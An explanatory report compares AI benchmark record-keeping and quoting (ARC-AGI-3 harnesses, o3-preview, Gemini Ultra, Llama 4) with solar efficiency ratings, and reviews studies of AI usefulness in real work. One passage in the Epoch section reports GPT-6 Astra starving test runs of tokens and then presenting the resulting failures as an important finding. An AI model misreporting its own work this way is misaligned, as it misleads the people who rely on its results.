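This separation did not prevent a dispute over an Intel compiler. In February 2024, ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* reported that SPEC had added a notice to a large number of results, more than 2,600 according to Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks*. In the notice on one results page, SPEC (2023) explains that the compiler sped up one test program by using "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset", and that SPEC would no longer publish results that used this optimisation. SPEC left the existing results online and doesn't call them non-compliant or invalid in the notice, although some press coverage suggested it did. The page appears to have only a base result, so the optimisation had affected the stricter of the two classes.

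SPEC's rules for its 2026 benchmark, which replaced the 2017 version in November, give a more precise test for such optimisations. A compiler may not rely on information that could only have come from the benchmark. An optimisation normally passes if it makes an independently written, real-world program more than 1.75% faster, based on the median of ten runs. SPEC has no independent auditor, but any member can ask for the raw files behind a published claim, and the other members must receive them within ten working days.

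SPEC also has rules for quoting results, which Oracle's *Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) CPU 2017 benchmark results License* reproduces. A researcher who publishes a non-compliant figure must label it clearly. Charts and tables need to include enough context to avoid misleading readers, because people often copy them without the surrounding text.

### Who measures, and who may say what

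| | ARC Prize | MLPerf | SPEC processor tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who measures | ARC Prize, for verified scores | The company that submits the result | The tester |
| Who checks | An academic panel reviews the methods, but not every result | Competing companies | SPEC's members, if the tester submits the result or a member asks for a review |
| What is separate | Verified, Community and competition boards; two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 | Closed and Open divisions; three availability categories | Base and peak results |
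| Who may say what | Only makers of verified entries may display the badge; they need not name the harness | Anyone making a comparison must name differences in division, category and number of chips | Anyone publishing a result must follow SPEC's rules or mark it as an estimate |

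## What happens to the conditions when an AI score is quoted?

When companies and journalists quote an AI score, they often move the test conditions to a footnote or leave them out. In September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The 99.9% score was the one that spread, usually without the name of the harness. The separate record didn't prevent this, but it gave reporters a fair comparison they could publish instead.

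### How ARC-AGI-3 turns moves into a score

Each ARC-AGI-3 game has at least six levels. At every turn, the model receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and presses one of five keys, selects undo or clicks on a cell. Nothing in the game moves until the model acts, so slow thinking doesn't lower the score. The benchmark's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), counts only the actions that affect the game, and not reasoning, tool calls or internal retries, however many there are.

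For each level, ARC Prize compares the number of actions the model needs with the median among the human testers who completed that level. If the median is 40, a model that finishes the level in 80 actions loses marks. ARC Prize chose this measure partly because it penalises a program that tries everything blindly, and partly because it works the same way for people and machines.

A score of 100% therefore means human-level efficiency throughout. Doing better than the human median appears to earn no extra credit. In one run, Astra used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the median and scored 98.6%.

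The human median is a demanding standard because it leaves out everyone who failed the level. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Astra's 62.7% may already be better than a typical person's, although it comes from a different set of games, which ARC Prize expects to be easier.

Scores on the test rose very quickly under either condition. When ARC Prize released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*).

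### Twelve runs of one model

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses, using six levels of reasoning effort with each. Only the Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
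| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Changing the reasoning effort changed Astra's score by 45 points with the Standard harness but only 3 with the Provider Adapter. Even with reasoning switched off, Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter than at maximum effort with the Standard harness.

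In the bottom row, reasoning is off, so there should be little hidden reasoning for the adapter to preserve. Most of the gain from 35.2% to 96.7% therefore probably comes from how the adapter handles the conversation. This is only an inference, because ARC Prize did not publish separate scores for the adapter's two features.

With the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model that can't reason privately puts more of its thinking into its notes, which the Standard harness keeps. But each figure comes from a single run, so some of the difference may be luck.

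Each increase in reasoning made the adapter runs cheaper. ARC Prize also found that the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens on the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses. Even so, the 99.9% run cost about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

Both of the famous scores are the best of six. OpenAI's launch page says that it lists each model's highest score at any effort level. At maximum effort the adapter score was 98.6%, the same figure OpenAI gave in a draft it sent to journalists before the launch, according to The Next Web. Choosing the best run added at most 3 points to the adapter score. The choice matters much more with the Standard harness, where Astra scored 17.5% at low effort, the setting a customer might use to get quick answers.

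### From the launch page to the news

The mismatched comparison appears in OpenAI's own launch material. Below the 99.9% claim, a results table lists ARC-AGI-3 scores of 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The Sol and Opus 5 scores come from ARC Prize's original generic harness.

A footnote to the 99.9% says that OpenAI used its own harness, "which changes two settings to better match real-world performance". The footnote doesn't mention the 62.7%, or that the other two models in the row were tested with a different harness. A careful reader learns that Astra's conditions were unusual but can't tell how much this matters.

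OpenAI had good reason to know that the harness mattered, because it had shown in July that its own settings almost tripled Sol's score on the public games. A commenter on the forum Hacker News quoted OpenAI's launch scorecard as estimating that Sol would score "in the ballpark of ~30%" with the harness used for Astra. There are therefore three possible figures for Astra's lead over Sol:

| Comparison | Astra | Sol | Lead in points |
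|---|---|---|---|
| Both with the Standard harness | 62.7% | 7.8% | 54.9 |
| Both with OpenAI's settings (Sol's score estimated) | 99.9% | about 30% | about 70 |
| Different harnesses, as in OpenAI's table | 99.9% | 7.8% | 92.1 |

Astra is far ahead in all three, so the mismatch exaggerates a real improvement. It could matter more for Opus 5. The Next Web reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia, after scoring 30.2% without it. A model can clear every level and still score below 100% if it uses too many moves, but much of the 70-point gap between Opus 5 and Astra in OpenAI's table may be due to software.

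The Next Web's launch report on 4 September repeated the 99.9% and compared it with Astra's predecessor. In a follow-up, *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, it wrote that Astra had reached human parity on a benchmark that OpenAI did not administer. ARC Prize ran the test independently, but with memory features that OpenAI had designed. The Next Web later acknowledged that both reports had left out the harness.

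The claim of human parity was quoted without its test conditions in several places. It rests on ARC Prize's finding that Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. That finding comes from the adapter run at maximum effort, which scored 98.6%, not from the 99.9% run or either kind of Standard result. OpenAI's launch page quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, giving the 96% without naming a harness. ARC Prize's own launch post on X, reproduced in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), gave the 63% first and then the 99% with the adapter named, but its next line gave the 96% without any conditions.

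Some people went further and linked the launch to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI. ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The disagreement is only partly about the harness, because even a score of 100% with the Standard harness would be a result on short puzzle games.

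Other reporters used ARC Prize's separate results from the start. On launch day, Buntz gave both the 62.7% and the adapter score in the headline, with the 62.7% first, and correctly attributed the 96% to the maximum-effort run. The New Stack, a technology news site, published the two scores side by side the next day, according to The Next Web. Almost two months later, EconoTimes (2026) still gave both scores in a headline, with the costs in the text.

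These examples show that journalists could find the second score within hours. If ARC Prize had published only the adapter result, Buntz could not have put 62.7% in a headline, and The Next Web could not have replaced the 92-point comparison with a fair one. The examples don't show how common each kind of report was.

### Scores that changed after the launch

Other figures on OpenAI's launch page were harder to check. According to The Next Web, Emily Forlini of Fortune compared saved copies of the page and found that five of these figures had changed after publication. Astra's listed rate of false statements on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The listed FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78%, and finally to 83%.

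One of the changes came from different test conditions. Sol's score on a hacking test rose from 5.5% to 11.5% because the new figure came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell. The company told Fortune it was looking into restoring the old score. It also said most evaluations vary by a few points, depending on the model version, the harness and the run.

Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call it "benchmaxxing" when a company repeats a test under different conditions until the score improves. They found that OpenAI's documentation for the internal test didn't include the number of questions. Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel offered a more innocent explanation, that the model, settings and grading often keep changing until the last hours before a launch. Some of the revisions also helped Anthropic's models.

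Chen suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published score. This would be useful even without an outside record keeper. On ARC-AGI-3, a reader could compare OpenAI's figure with ARC Prize's table, but nobody outside the company had a second measurement for the internal test.

### Should the harness keep a model's memory?

In arguing for its own settings, OpenAI first noted that Sol had solved long-standing problems in mathematics and completed the video game *Pokémon FireRed*, but scored only 7.8% on simple puzzle games. OpenAI blamed the low score on the generic harness, which it said discarded the model's private reasoning and its oldest moves.

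OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning as a conversation goes on, and its products work the same way. In OpenAI's view, a harness that deletes this reasoning tests the model under conditions in which nobody uses it. The human baseline gives this view some support, because the people who played the games had no notepad but could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier.

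ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet accepted much of this argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he would not allow a harness that was built to solve the benchmark or that contained knowledge of its format. He would accept general settings that every customer can use. He recognised that it might be unfair for companies to use different settings, but considered this tolerable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

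The generic harness may also not have been neutral. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had connected to Sol through an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If it did, the harness may not have been a fair common condition, because it would have handicapped OpenAI's model more than Anthropic's.

The argument for the Standard harness is that it gives the model all the information a player needs and lets it choose what to write down. Astra's notes show that choosing what to write down is itself a skill. Astra invented a compact shorthand for each game, in which "extend8 to3", for example, stood for a planned move of one of the mechanisms. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but less precisely. A Standard score therefore reflects both how well a model learns a game and how well it records what it has learned.

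The July dispute produced a mismatched comparison of its own. The Decoder reported that Sol's 38.3% with OpenAI's settings beat Opus 5's 30.2%, and it explained that OpenAI hadn't used the official harness. But the games were different as well. OpenAI had used the public games, where Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness, compared with 7.8% on the semi-private games used for Opus 5's score. If OpenAI's settings had the same proportional effect on the semi-private games, Sol would score

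$$7.8\% \times \frac{38.3}{13.3} \approx 22\%$$

and would be behind Opus 5. OpenAI's later estimate of about 30% would make the two models roughly equal. Neither figure is a measurement, and Opus 5 might also have improved with its own developer's settings.

### The next model and the same omission

On 4 December 2026, ARC Prize released results that included newer models' scores with both harnesses, according to the news site Paktechstan. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the Provider Adapter, the first model to do so, and 70.3% with the Standard harness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest Standard score, 81.2%.

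ARC Prize's own results page makes this hard to see. In late November, it had a single column for ARC-AGI-3, and the table's text did not name the harness for any score. The next table compares that column with the Standard scores.

| Model | Standard harness | Score in ARC Prize's single column |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.00% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.95% |
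| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.46% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 7.78% |

The column evidently gives each model's best available score, which is a Standard score for Sol and an adapter score for the two Astra models and Gemini 4 Argon. Fable 5.2's 97.72% is presumably an adapter score too, because it is well above the model's Standard result. Anyone who reads down the column will repeat the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% that The Next Web had to correct, even though ARC Prize's policy is to label the harness for each result.

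The choice of harness also changes which model ranks higher. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 10.9 points with the Standard harness and trails it by 2.3 in the single column. A customer who wants the best model on this test could reasonably choose either, depending on whether they will use its developer's memory features.

The Standard scores are now more informative about progress. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the Standard score rose by 7.6 points, while the adapter score could rise by only a fraction of a point before reaching the maximum. Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon are almost level in the single column but 31 points apart with the Standard harness.

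News reports again differed in whether they gave the conditions behind the new score. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), a Brazilian report from 18 November, gave the 100% in its headline without mentioning the harness. Paktechstan said below its headline that the score needed a special test setup, and later gave the 70.3%. Paktechstan's report came after ARC Prize's December results, so the difference may have more to do with the information each writer had than with how careful they were.

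Paktechstan's account also includes a competition score, which readers could easily but wrongly compare with verified scores. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's verified 70.3%, but the two scores don't show which system is better.

### o3-preview: two levels of computation

ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's reasoning model o3 when OpenAI previewed it in December 2024. On the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, an earlier benchmark made of grid puzzles, o3-preview scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's $10,000 limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. The main difference was that the system produced its final answers from six attempts at each puzzle in the first condition and 1,024 in the second.

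The two o3 results had separate records from the first day, and ARC Prize put the cheaper one first in its announcement. Many reports still emphasised the 87.5% score, which was above the 85% needed for the grand prize in the foundation's competition. The competition also had strict limits on computing power, so neither result could have won it.

The record omitted the cost of the larger run, which ARC Prize did not publish at OpenAI's request. ARC Prize did give a cost of about $20 per puzzle for the smaller run, and readers could multiply this by 172 to get roughly $3,400 per puzzle for the larger one, or more than $300,000 for all hundred puzzles.

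OpenAI released o3 to customers in April 2025, and ARC Prize tested the released model. It scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort. OpenAI confirmed that this model was different from the one it had previewed, and ARC Prize kept the older results under the name "o3-preview". The separate name did not change the December headlines, but it prevented the 87.5% from becoming the official score of a product that had never achieved it.

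### Gemini Ultra: 32 answers compared with one

Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023 with a score of 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The company presented it as the first model to outperform human experts, whose estimated score was 89.8%. Its comparison table listed OpenAI's GPT-4 at 86.4%.

The two models had answered under different conditions. Gemini Ultra wrote out its reasoning 32 times for each question. If enough of the 32 answers agreed, the system used the most common one, and otherwise it used the model's single most likely answer. GPT-4's 86.4% came from one answer to each question, after five worked examples. Google's technical report gave both models' scores under both conditions:

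| Condition | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 reasoned answers | 90.0% | 87.3% |
| One answer after five examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |

Gemini Ultra led by 2.7 points in the first condition and trailed by 2.7 in the second. Unlike pass@k, which counts a success if any attempt is right, Google's method chose a final answer without using the answer key. A customer could therefore have used it too, but it would have cost much more than asking once.

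No independent record keeper had separate classes for the two methods. Only Google's own documents separated them, using small labels beside the scores to identify the conditions. The labels did not change the company's headline claim, which depended on the 32-answer method because the score from the other method, 83.7%, is below the estimate for human experts. But because Google had published all four scores, critics could point out the reversal without repeating the test.

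### Llama 4: a different model on the leaderboard

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised a score of 1417 for one of them, Maverick, on LMArena, a public ranking where visitors compare two anonymous chatbot answers and vote for the better one. The score put Maverick in second place.

Meta entered a different version of its model on LMArena from the one people could download. It had adapted this version for conversation and described it in the announcement as an "experimental chat version". The test conditions were the same for every entrant, but the missing information was which model Meta had entered. A similar mistake in solar research would be to publish the efficiency of a special laboratory cell under the name of a commercial panel.

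At first, LMArena had no separate entry for the downloadable model, so the advertised rank was the only one available. After users complained, it published a sample of the votes, said Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and changed its rules. It also added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd.

That second entry corrected the record within about a week, but only after the press had covered Meta's launch. The dispute over Meta's other results lasted longer. According to The Next Web, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said that the company had fudged the Llama 4 results.

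## How far do records differ from performance in ordinary use?

A well-run solar system usually delivers 10% to 20% less electricity than the amount calculated from its rating and the available sunlight, and engineers can estimate most of that loss before installing the system. AI models can fall much further short of their benchmark scores in real work, and there is no standard way to predict the shortfall. GPT-6 Astra, which scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with its developer's memory features, met 65% of the requirements in an October 2026 test based on a research organisation's everyday work.

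### From a record cell to a panel

Larger solar devices are usually less efficient than small ones. Green and colleagues list several materials in Version 66 both as single cells and as groups of connected cells:

| Material | Single cell, about 1 cm² | Small group, 19 to 27 cm² | Larger group, 204 to 399 cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perovskite | 26.9% | 23.9% | 20.6% |
| Organic | 15.8% | 15.7% | 14.5% |
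| Dye-sensitised | 11.9% | 10.7% | 8.8% |

Efficiency falls from the single cell to the larger group by 23% for perovskites, 8% for organic cells and 26% for dye-sensitised cells. A larger device loses area between cells and power as current travels through thin conducting layers, and one weak cell in a series limits the others. Different teams made the perovskite devices, so some of that drop may come from their skill or materials. Sharp made all three dye-sensitised devices, which makes that row a better guide to the effect of size.

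Silicon manufacturers have had decades to reduce these losses, and in Version 68 their record module is only 1.4 percentage points less efficient than their record unmasked cell. Panels on sale are less efficient than the record module, because their makers also have to keep the price down. A panel that produces 400 watts from 1.8 square metres under standard test conditions has an efficiency of about 22%.

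### Weaker light and heat

Once the panel is on a roof, the light is usually weaker than one sun and the cells are usually hotter than 25 °C. A simple correction for both is

$$P = P_{STC} \times \frac{G}{1000} \times \left[1 - \gamma\,(T - 25)\right]$$

P_STC is the panel's power under standard test conditions, G is the light in watts per square metre, T is the cell temperature in °C, and γ is the share of power lost per degree. Suppose the 400-watt panel receives 800 watts per square metre, its cells are at 50 °C, and it loses 0.3% per degree:

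$$400 \times 0.8 \times (1 - 0.003 \times 25) = 296 \text{ W}$$

Weaker light accounts for 80 of the missing 104 watts, and heat for the other 24. Only the heat reduces the efficiency in this calculation, from about 22.2% to 20.6%, because weaker light reduces the input and the output in the same proportion.

Engineers can also estimate the temperature from the weather. A common formula is

$$T = T_{air} + \frac{G}{u_0 + u_1 v}$$

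where v is the wind speed in metres per second, and u₀ and u₁ describe how easily the panel sheds heat. With plausible values of 25 and 7, a panel under 800 watts per square metre is at 50 °C when the air is at 25 °C and the wind blows at 1 metre per second. In a wind of 5 metres per second it would be at about 38 °C and produce 307 watts instead of 296.

The power correction slightly overestimates output in dim light, because a cell's voltage falls with the logarithm of the light. At a fifth of a sun, the formula for concentrated light gives a loss of about 0.041 volts per junction. That is 5.6% of the 0.745 volts of LONGi's record silicon cell in Version 66, although lower resistance losses offset part of this loss.

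### Dirt, wiring and ageing

Dirt blocks some of the light, and the loss depends on dust, rain and how often somebody cleans the panel. The wiring loses some power as heat, and so does the inverter, which converts the panel's direct current to the alternating current that buildings use. Silicon panels also typically lose 0.5% to 1% of their power each year.

The next table continues the example. The percentages for dirt, wiring and ageing are assumptions, and a real site could differ a good deal.

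| Condition | Loss at this step | Power left |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test conditions | | 400 W |
| Light of 800 W/m² | 20% | 320 W |
| Cells at 50 °C | 7.5% | 296 W |
| Dirt | 3% | 287 W |
| Wiring and inverter | 4% | 276 W |
| Ten years of ageing | 5% | 262 W |

An ideal panel that kept its rated efficiency would produce 320 watts in this light, so the real one delivers 82% of the ideal. Engineers call this share the performance ratio. They normally calculate it over a year:

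$$PR = \frac{E}{P_{STC} \times H / G_{STC}}$$

Here E is the electricity delivered, H is the year's sunlight per square metre of panel, and G_STC is 1 kilowatt per square metre. A 4-kilowatt system that receives 1,700 kilowatt-hours per square metre would ideally deliver 6,800 kilowatt-hours. If the meter records 5,600, the performance ratio is 82%.

Well-run modern systems usually have performance ratios between 80% and 90%. A cloudy year barely lowers the ratio, since the formula divides by the sunlight received, but a hot year does lower it. A system's overall efficiency is its performance ratio multiplied by the rated efficiency of its panels, so a system with 22% panels and a performance ratio of 82% turns about 18% of the sunlight into usable electricity.

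### A standard for estimating a year's output

Two panels with the same power rating can produce different amounts of electricity over a year. For example, two 400-watt panels may lose 0.3% and 0.25% of their power for each degree above 25 °C. At 800 watts of sunlight per square metre and a panel temperature of 50 °C, the first delivers 296 watts and the second 300. *Climatic Rating of PV Modules* (2021), from the International Energy Agency's solar power programme (IEA PVPS), describes an industry moving from ratings in watts towards ratings in kilowatt-hours.

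The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) has a standard for this, IEC 61853. PVMET's *Energy Rating*, a wiki page on solar measurement, explains its four parts. In the first, testers measure the module's power at a range of light levels and temperatures. In the second, they measure how it responds to slanting light, how much it heats up in given weather and which wavelengths it uses. The third part sets out how to calculate the energy rating, and the fourth supplies a year of reference weather for each of six climates.

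The calculation estimates the module's output for every hour of the reference year, as PVMET's *Challenges of energy rating of bifacial and BIPV modules* describes. In simplified form, the year's energy is

$$E_{year} = \sum_{h=1}^{8760} P(G_h, T_h) \times 1\text{ hour}$$

where G_h is the usable light in hour h, after corrections for its angle and spectrum, and T_h is the module's temperature. Dividing E_year by the output of an ideal module in the same sunlight gives the climate-specific energy rating. If a 400-watt module would ideally produce 680 kilowatt-hours in a reference year and the calculation gives 630, its rating for that climate is 0.93.

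This rating resembles a performance ratio but covers only the module. *Uncertainty of Climate Specific Energy Rating (CSER) of PV Modules* lists four properties that affect it: how the module responds to heat, weak light, different spectra and different angles of light. Dirt, wiring and the inverter are not among them. IEC's *Photovoltaic (PV) module performance testing and energy rating* (2018) states that the rating is meant for comparing modules in a reference climate. To forecast the output of an actual rooftop system, an engineer uses local weather and subtracts the other losses.

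Although the IEC 61853-3 standard is detailed, some of its steps allow more than one interpretation. For this reason, research organisations ran ten versions of the calculation on the same input data for *PV module energy rating standard IEC 61853-3 intercomparison*. The exercise led to guidelines for checking the software.

### Test and operating conditions for concentrators

Concentrator modules have two official sets of conditions in a separate standard, IEC 62670. IEC's *Photovoltaic concentrators (CPV)* (2013) says that one represents performance in the sun under commonly measured weather, while the other is for testing. The aim is to give the power ratings on data sheets and nameplates a common basis. The European edition, *EN 62670-1:2014* (2014), uses these values:

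| | Standard test conditions | Standard operating conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sunlight | 1,000 W/m² | 900 W/m² |
| Temperature | Cell at 25 °C | Air at 20 °C |
| Wind | Not needed | 2 m/s |

The operating conditions fix the air temperature and let the cells heat up as they would outdoors. Suppose a module delivers 100 watts under test conditions, its cells reach 60 °C under operating conditions, and it loses 0.15% per degree. It would then deliver about

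$$100 \times 0.9 \times (1 - 0.0015 \times 35) \approx 85 \text{ W}$$

The 85-watt figure is closer to the module's output in daily use, but it is a standardised rating for one kind of weather. Two accurate data sheets for this module could differ by 15 watts, so a buyer has to check which test conditions the manufacturer used.

### How long perovskite cells last

The yearly loss in the rooftop example assumes a material that ages slowly. Perovskite cells can degrade much faster, so a record efficiency says little about how much electricity one will produce over several years. Almora, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *Device Performance of Emerging Photovoltaic Materials (Version 6)*, use three measures of ageing. The degradation rate is how fast efficiency falls, and the t95 lifetime is how long a cell keeps at least 95% of its starting efficiency. The stability-test energy yield is based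 on the total energy a cell delivers during the test:

$$E_{\Delta\tau} = \int_0^{\Delta\tau} P_{in} \times \eta(t)\,dt$$

P_in is the light power per square metre, η(t) is the efficiency at time t, and Δτ is the length of the test.

Suppose a cell starts at 25% efficiency under one sun and loses 5 percentage points every 1,000 hours. Its t95 lifetime is 250 hours, but in its first 1,000 hours it delivers 225 kilowatt-hours per square metre, compared with 220 for a stable 22% cell. After 2,000 hours the stable cell is ahead, with 440 kilowatt-hours per square metre against 400. Reports of energy output therefore have to state the length of the test, or a cell that degrades quickly may look better than a stable one.

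A rooftop that receives 1,700 kilowatt-hours of sunlight per square metre a year gets the equivalent of 1,700 hours of full sun, so a 1,000-hour test at full sun covers about seven months of its light. Many silicon panels have 25-year guarantees, or 42,500 hours at that rate. A continuous indoor test also leaves out the daily cycle of heating and cooling, unless the testers add it.

Several international institutions can certify a cell's efficiency, but Almora and colleagues describe standardised testing and certification of other properties as a work in progress. They found efficiencies above 27% for single perovskite cells and above 34% for silicon–perovskite tandems, but progress on stability was inconsistent, especially for complicated tandems. For flexible cells, they generally include a bending test only if the cell lost more than 1% of its efficiency, because a test that causes no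 damage probably didn't bend the cell enough to reveal its limits.

### Do developers work faster with AI?

A power meter can measure the output of solar panels on a roof, but AI models have no equivalent. Their value in ordinary use depends on whether they save people time and whether their work is good enough to keep. In early 2025, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial to measure whether AI saved people time.

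In a METR study, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature software projects on which they had an average of five years' experience, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and they took 19% longer to complete tasks, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

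METR began a larger trial in August 2025. METR (2026) reported results for 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks. AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and an estimated 4% for the new recruits (interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase), but both intervals include no effect.

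The true time saving was probably larger, because developers who relied on AI were increasingly avoiding the trial. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours without AI but only 2 with it, so the data left out these 90% savings. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made developers less willing to work without AI.

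METR thinks developers in early 2026 were probably faster with AI than those in early 2025, but it considers the second trial only very weak evidence of how much the speed-up has grown. Asking developers directly wouldn't settle the size of the effect, because the first trial showed that their own estimates can be quite unreliable. Neither trial covers the models of late 2026, so the 19% slowdown shouldn't be quoted as a description of current AI.

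### Would a project accept the code?

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from public software projects. It counts a repair as correct if it passes automated tests. A project's maintainers, who decide which code to accept, also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. In March, METR (2026) published a study in which four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 repairs by AI models for 95 of the benchmark's problems. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each repair.

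The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human repairs and accepted only 68%, although the projects had already accepted all of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For instance, if the maintainers accepted a model's repairs for 34% of problems, its adjusted score was 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests were not good enough to accept. Some had poor style, some broke other code, and some failed to solve the original problem.

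The gap varied by project and by model, so subtracting a fixed 24 points would not reliably convert one score to the other. The gap was 18 points for the scikit-learn project and 23 for Sphinx. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 problems and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but GPT-5's code was of substantially lower quality.

The five models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer ones may do better. METR notes that the models had only one attempt, whereas human developers normally revise their code after a review. The maintainers could not run the usual automated checks, but they ignored the projects' requirement for new tests, which made acceptance easier.

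### Can a model finish a paid job?

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete freelance projects without human help. It has 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, worth over $140,000. Human judges compare the AI's work with a professional's version and decide whether a client would accept it.

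When the index came out in October 2025, the best system completed 2.5% of the projects to this standard. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July 2026, reports 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The best result rose from 6 projects to about 38 in less than a year.

Some of the increase came from better test conditions. The newer models ran in their developers' own harnesses, with an added tool for operating a desktop computer and a second copy of the AI to criticise drafts. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two, because Fable 5's tokens cost more.

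An earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 covered only 218 of the 240 projects. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that US export controls had interrupted the evaluation. If the model had failed all 22 remaining projects, it would still have scored 14.6%, well above the others.

The index is closer to ordinary work than a puzzle game is, but it is still a standard test. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on benchmarks like this one to accompany real usefulness. They also warn that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean AI could do a whole job. A freelancer's job also includes finding clients and working out what they want.

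### An organisation tests its own work

The research organisation Epoch AI has tested more recent models on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, research reports and data-centre research. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee. Each model got one attempt at each task, with no human help.

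Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best in October 2026, each meeting 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. But Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). In one research task, Astra gave the models it was testing such a small token budget that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

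The 65% doesn't mean that AI could save 65% of the staff's time, because the requirements a model meets may be the easy ones and somebody still has to find and fix the mistakes. However, Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Leaving it out makes the test a little harder than Epoch's actual workload.

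Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. About eleven tasks at one organisation are a small sample, and a company with more routine work might get better results.

### Is there an energy rating for AI?

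No procedure comparable to IEC 61853 exists for AI. In principle, one could use a similar sum. If w_j is the share of a company's work that consists of tasks of type j, and p_j is the model's success rate on them, its expected success rate is

$$S = \sum_j w_j\,p_j$$

It is hard to find types of task for which a laboratory score predicts p_j. A solar module's output depends mainly on a few measurable quantities, such as light and temperature. In coding, the length of a task is a useful guide to its difficulty, but the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on Remote Labor Index projects that took professionals longer. Models could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they couldn't do some jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music.

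A correction based on older models can also fail on newer ones. To avoid paying human judges, the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the index and adjusted it until its average matched the human verdicts on four earlier models. It then applied the same judge to two new ones:

| Models | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
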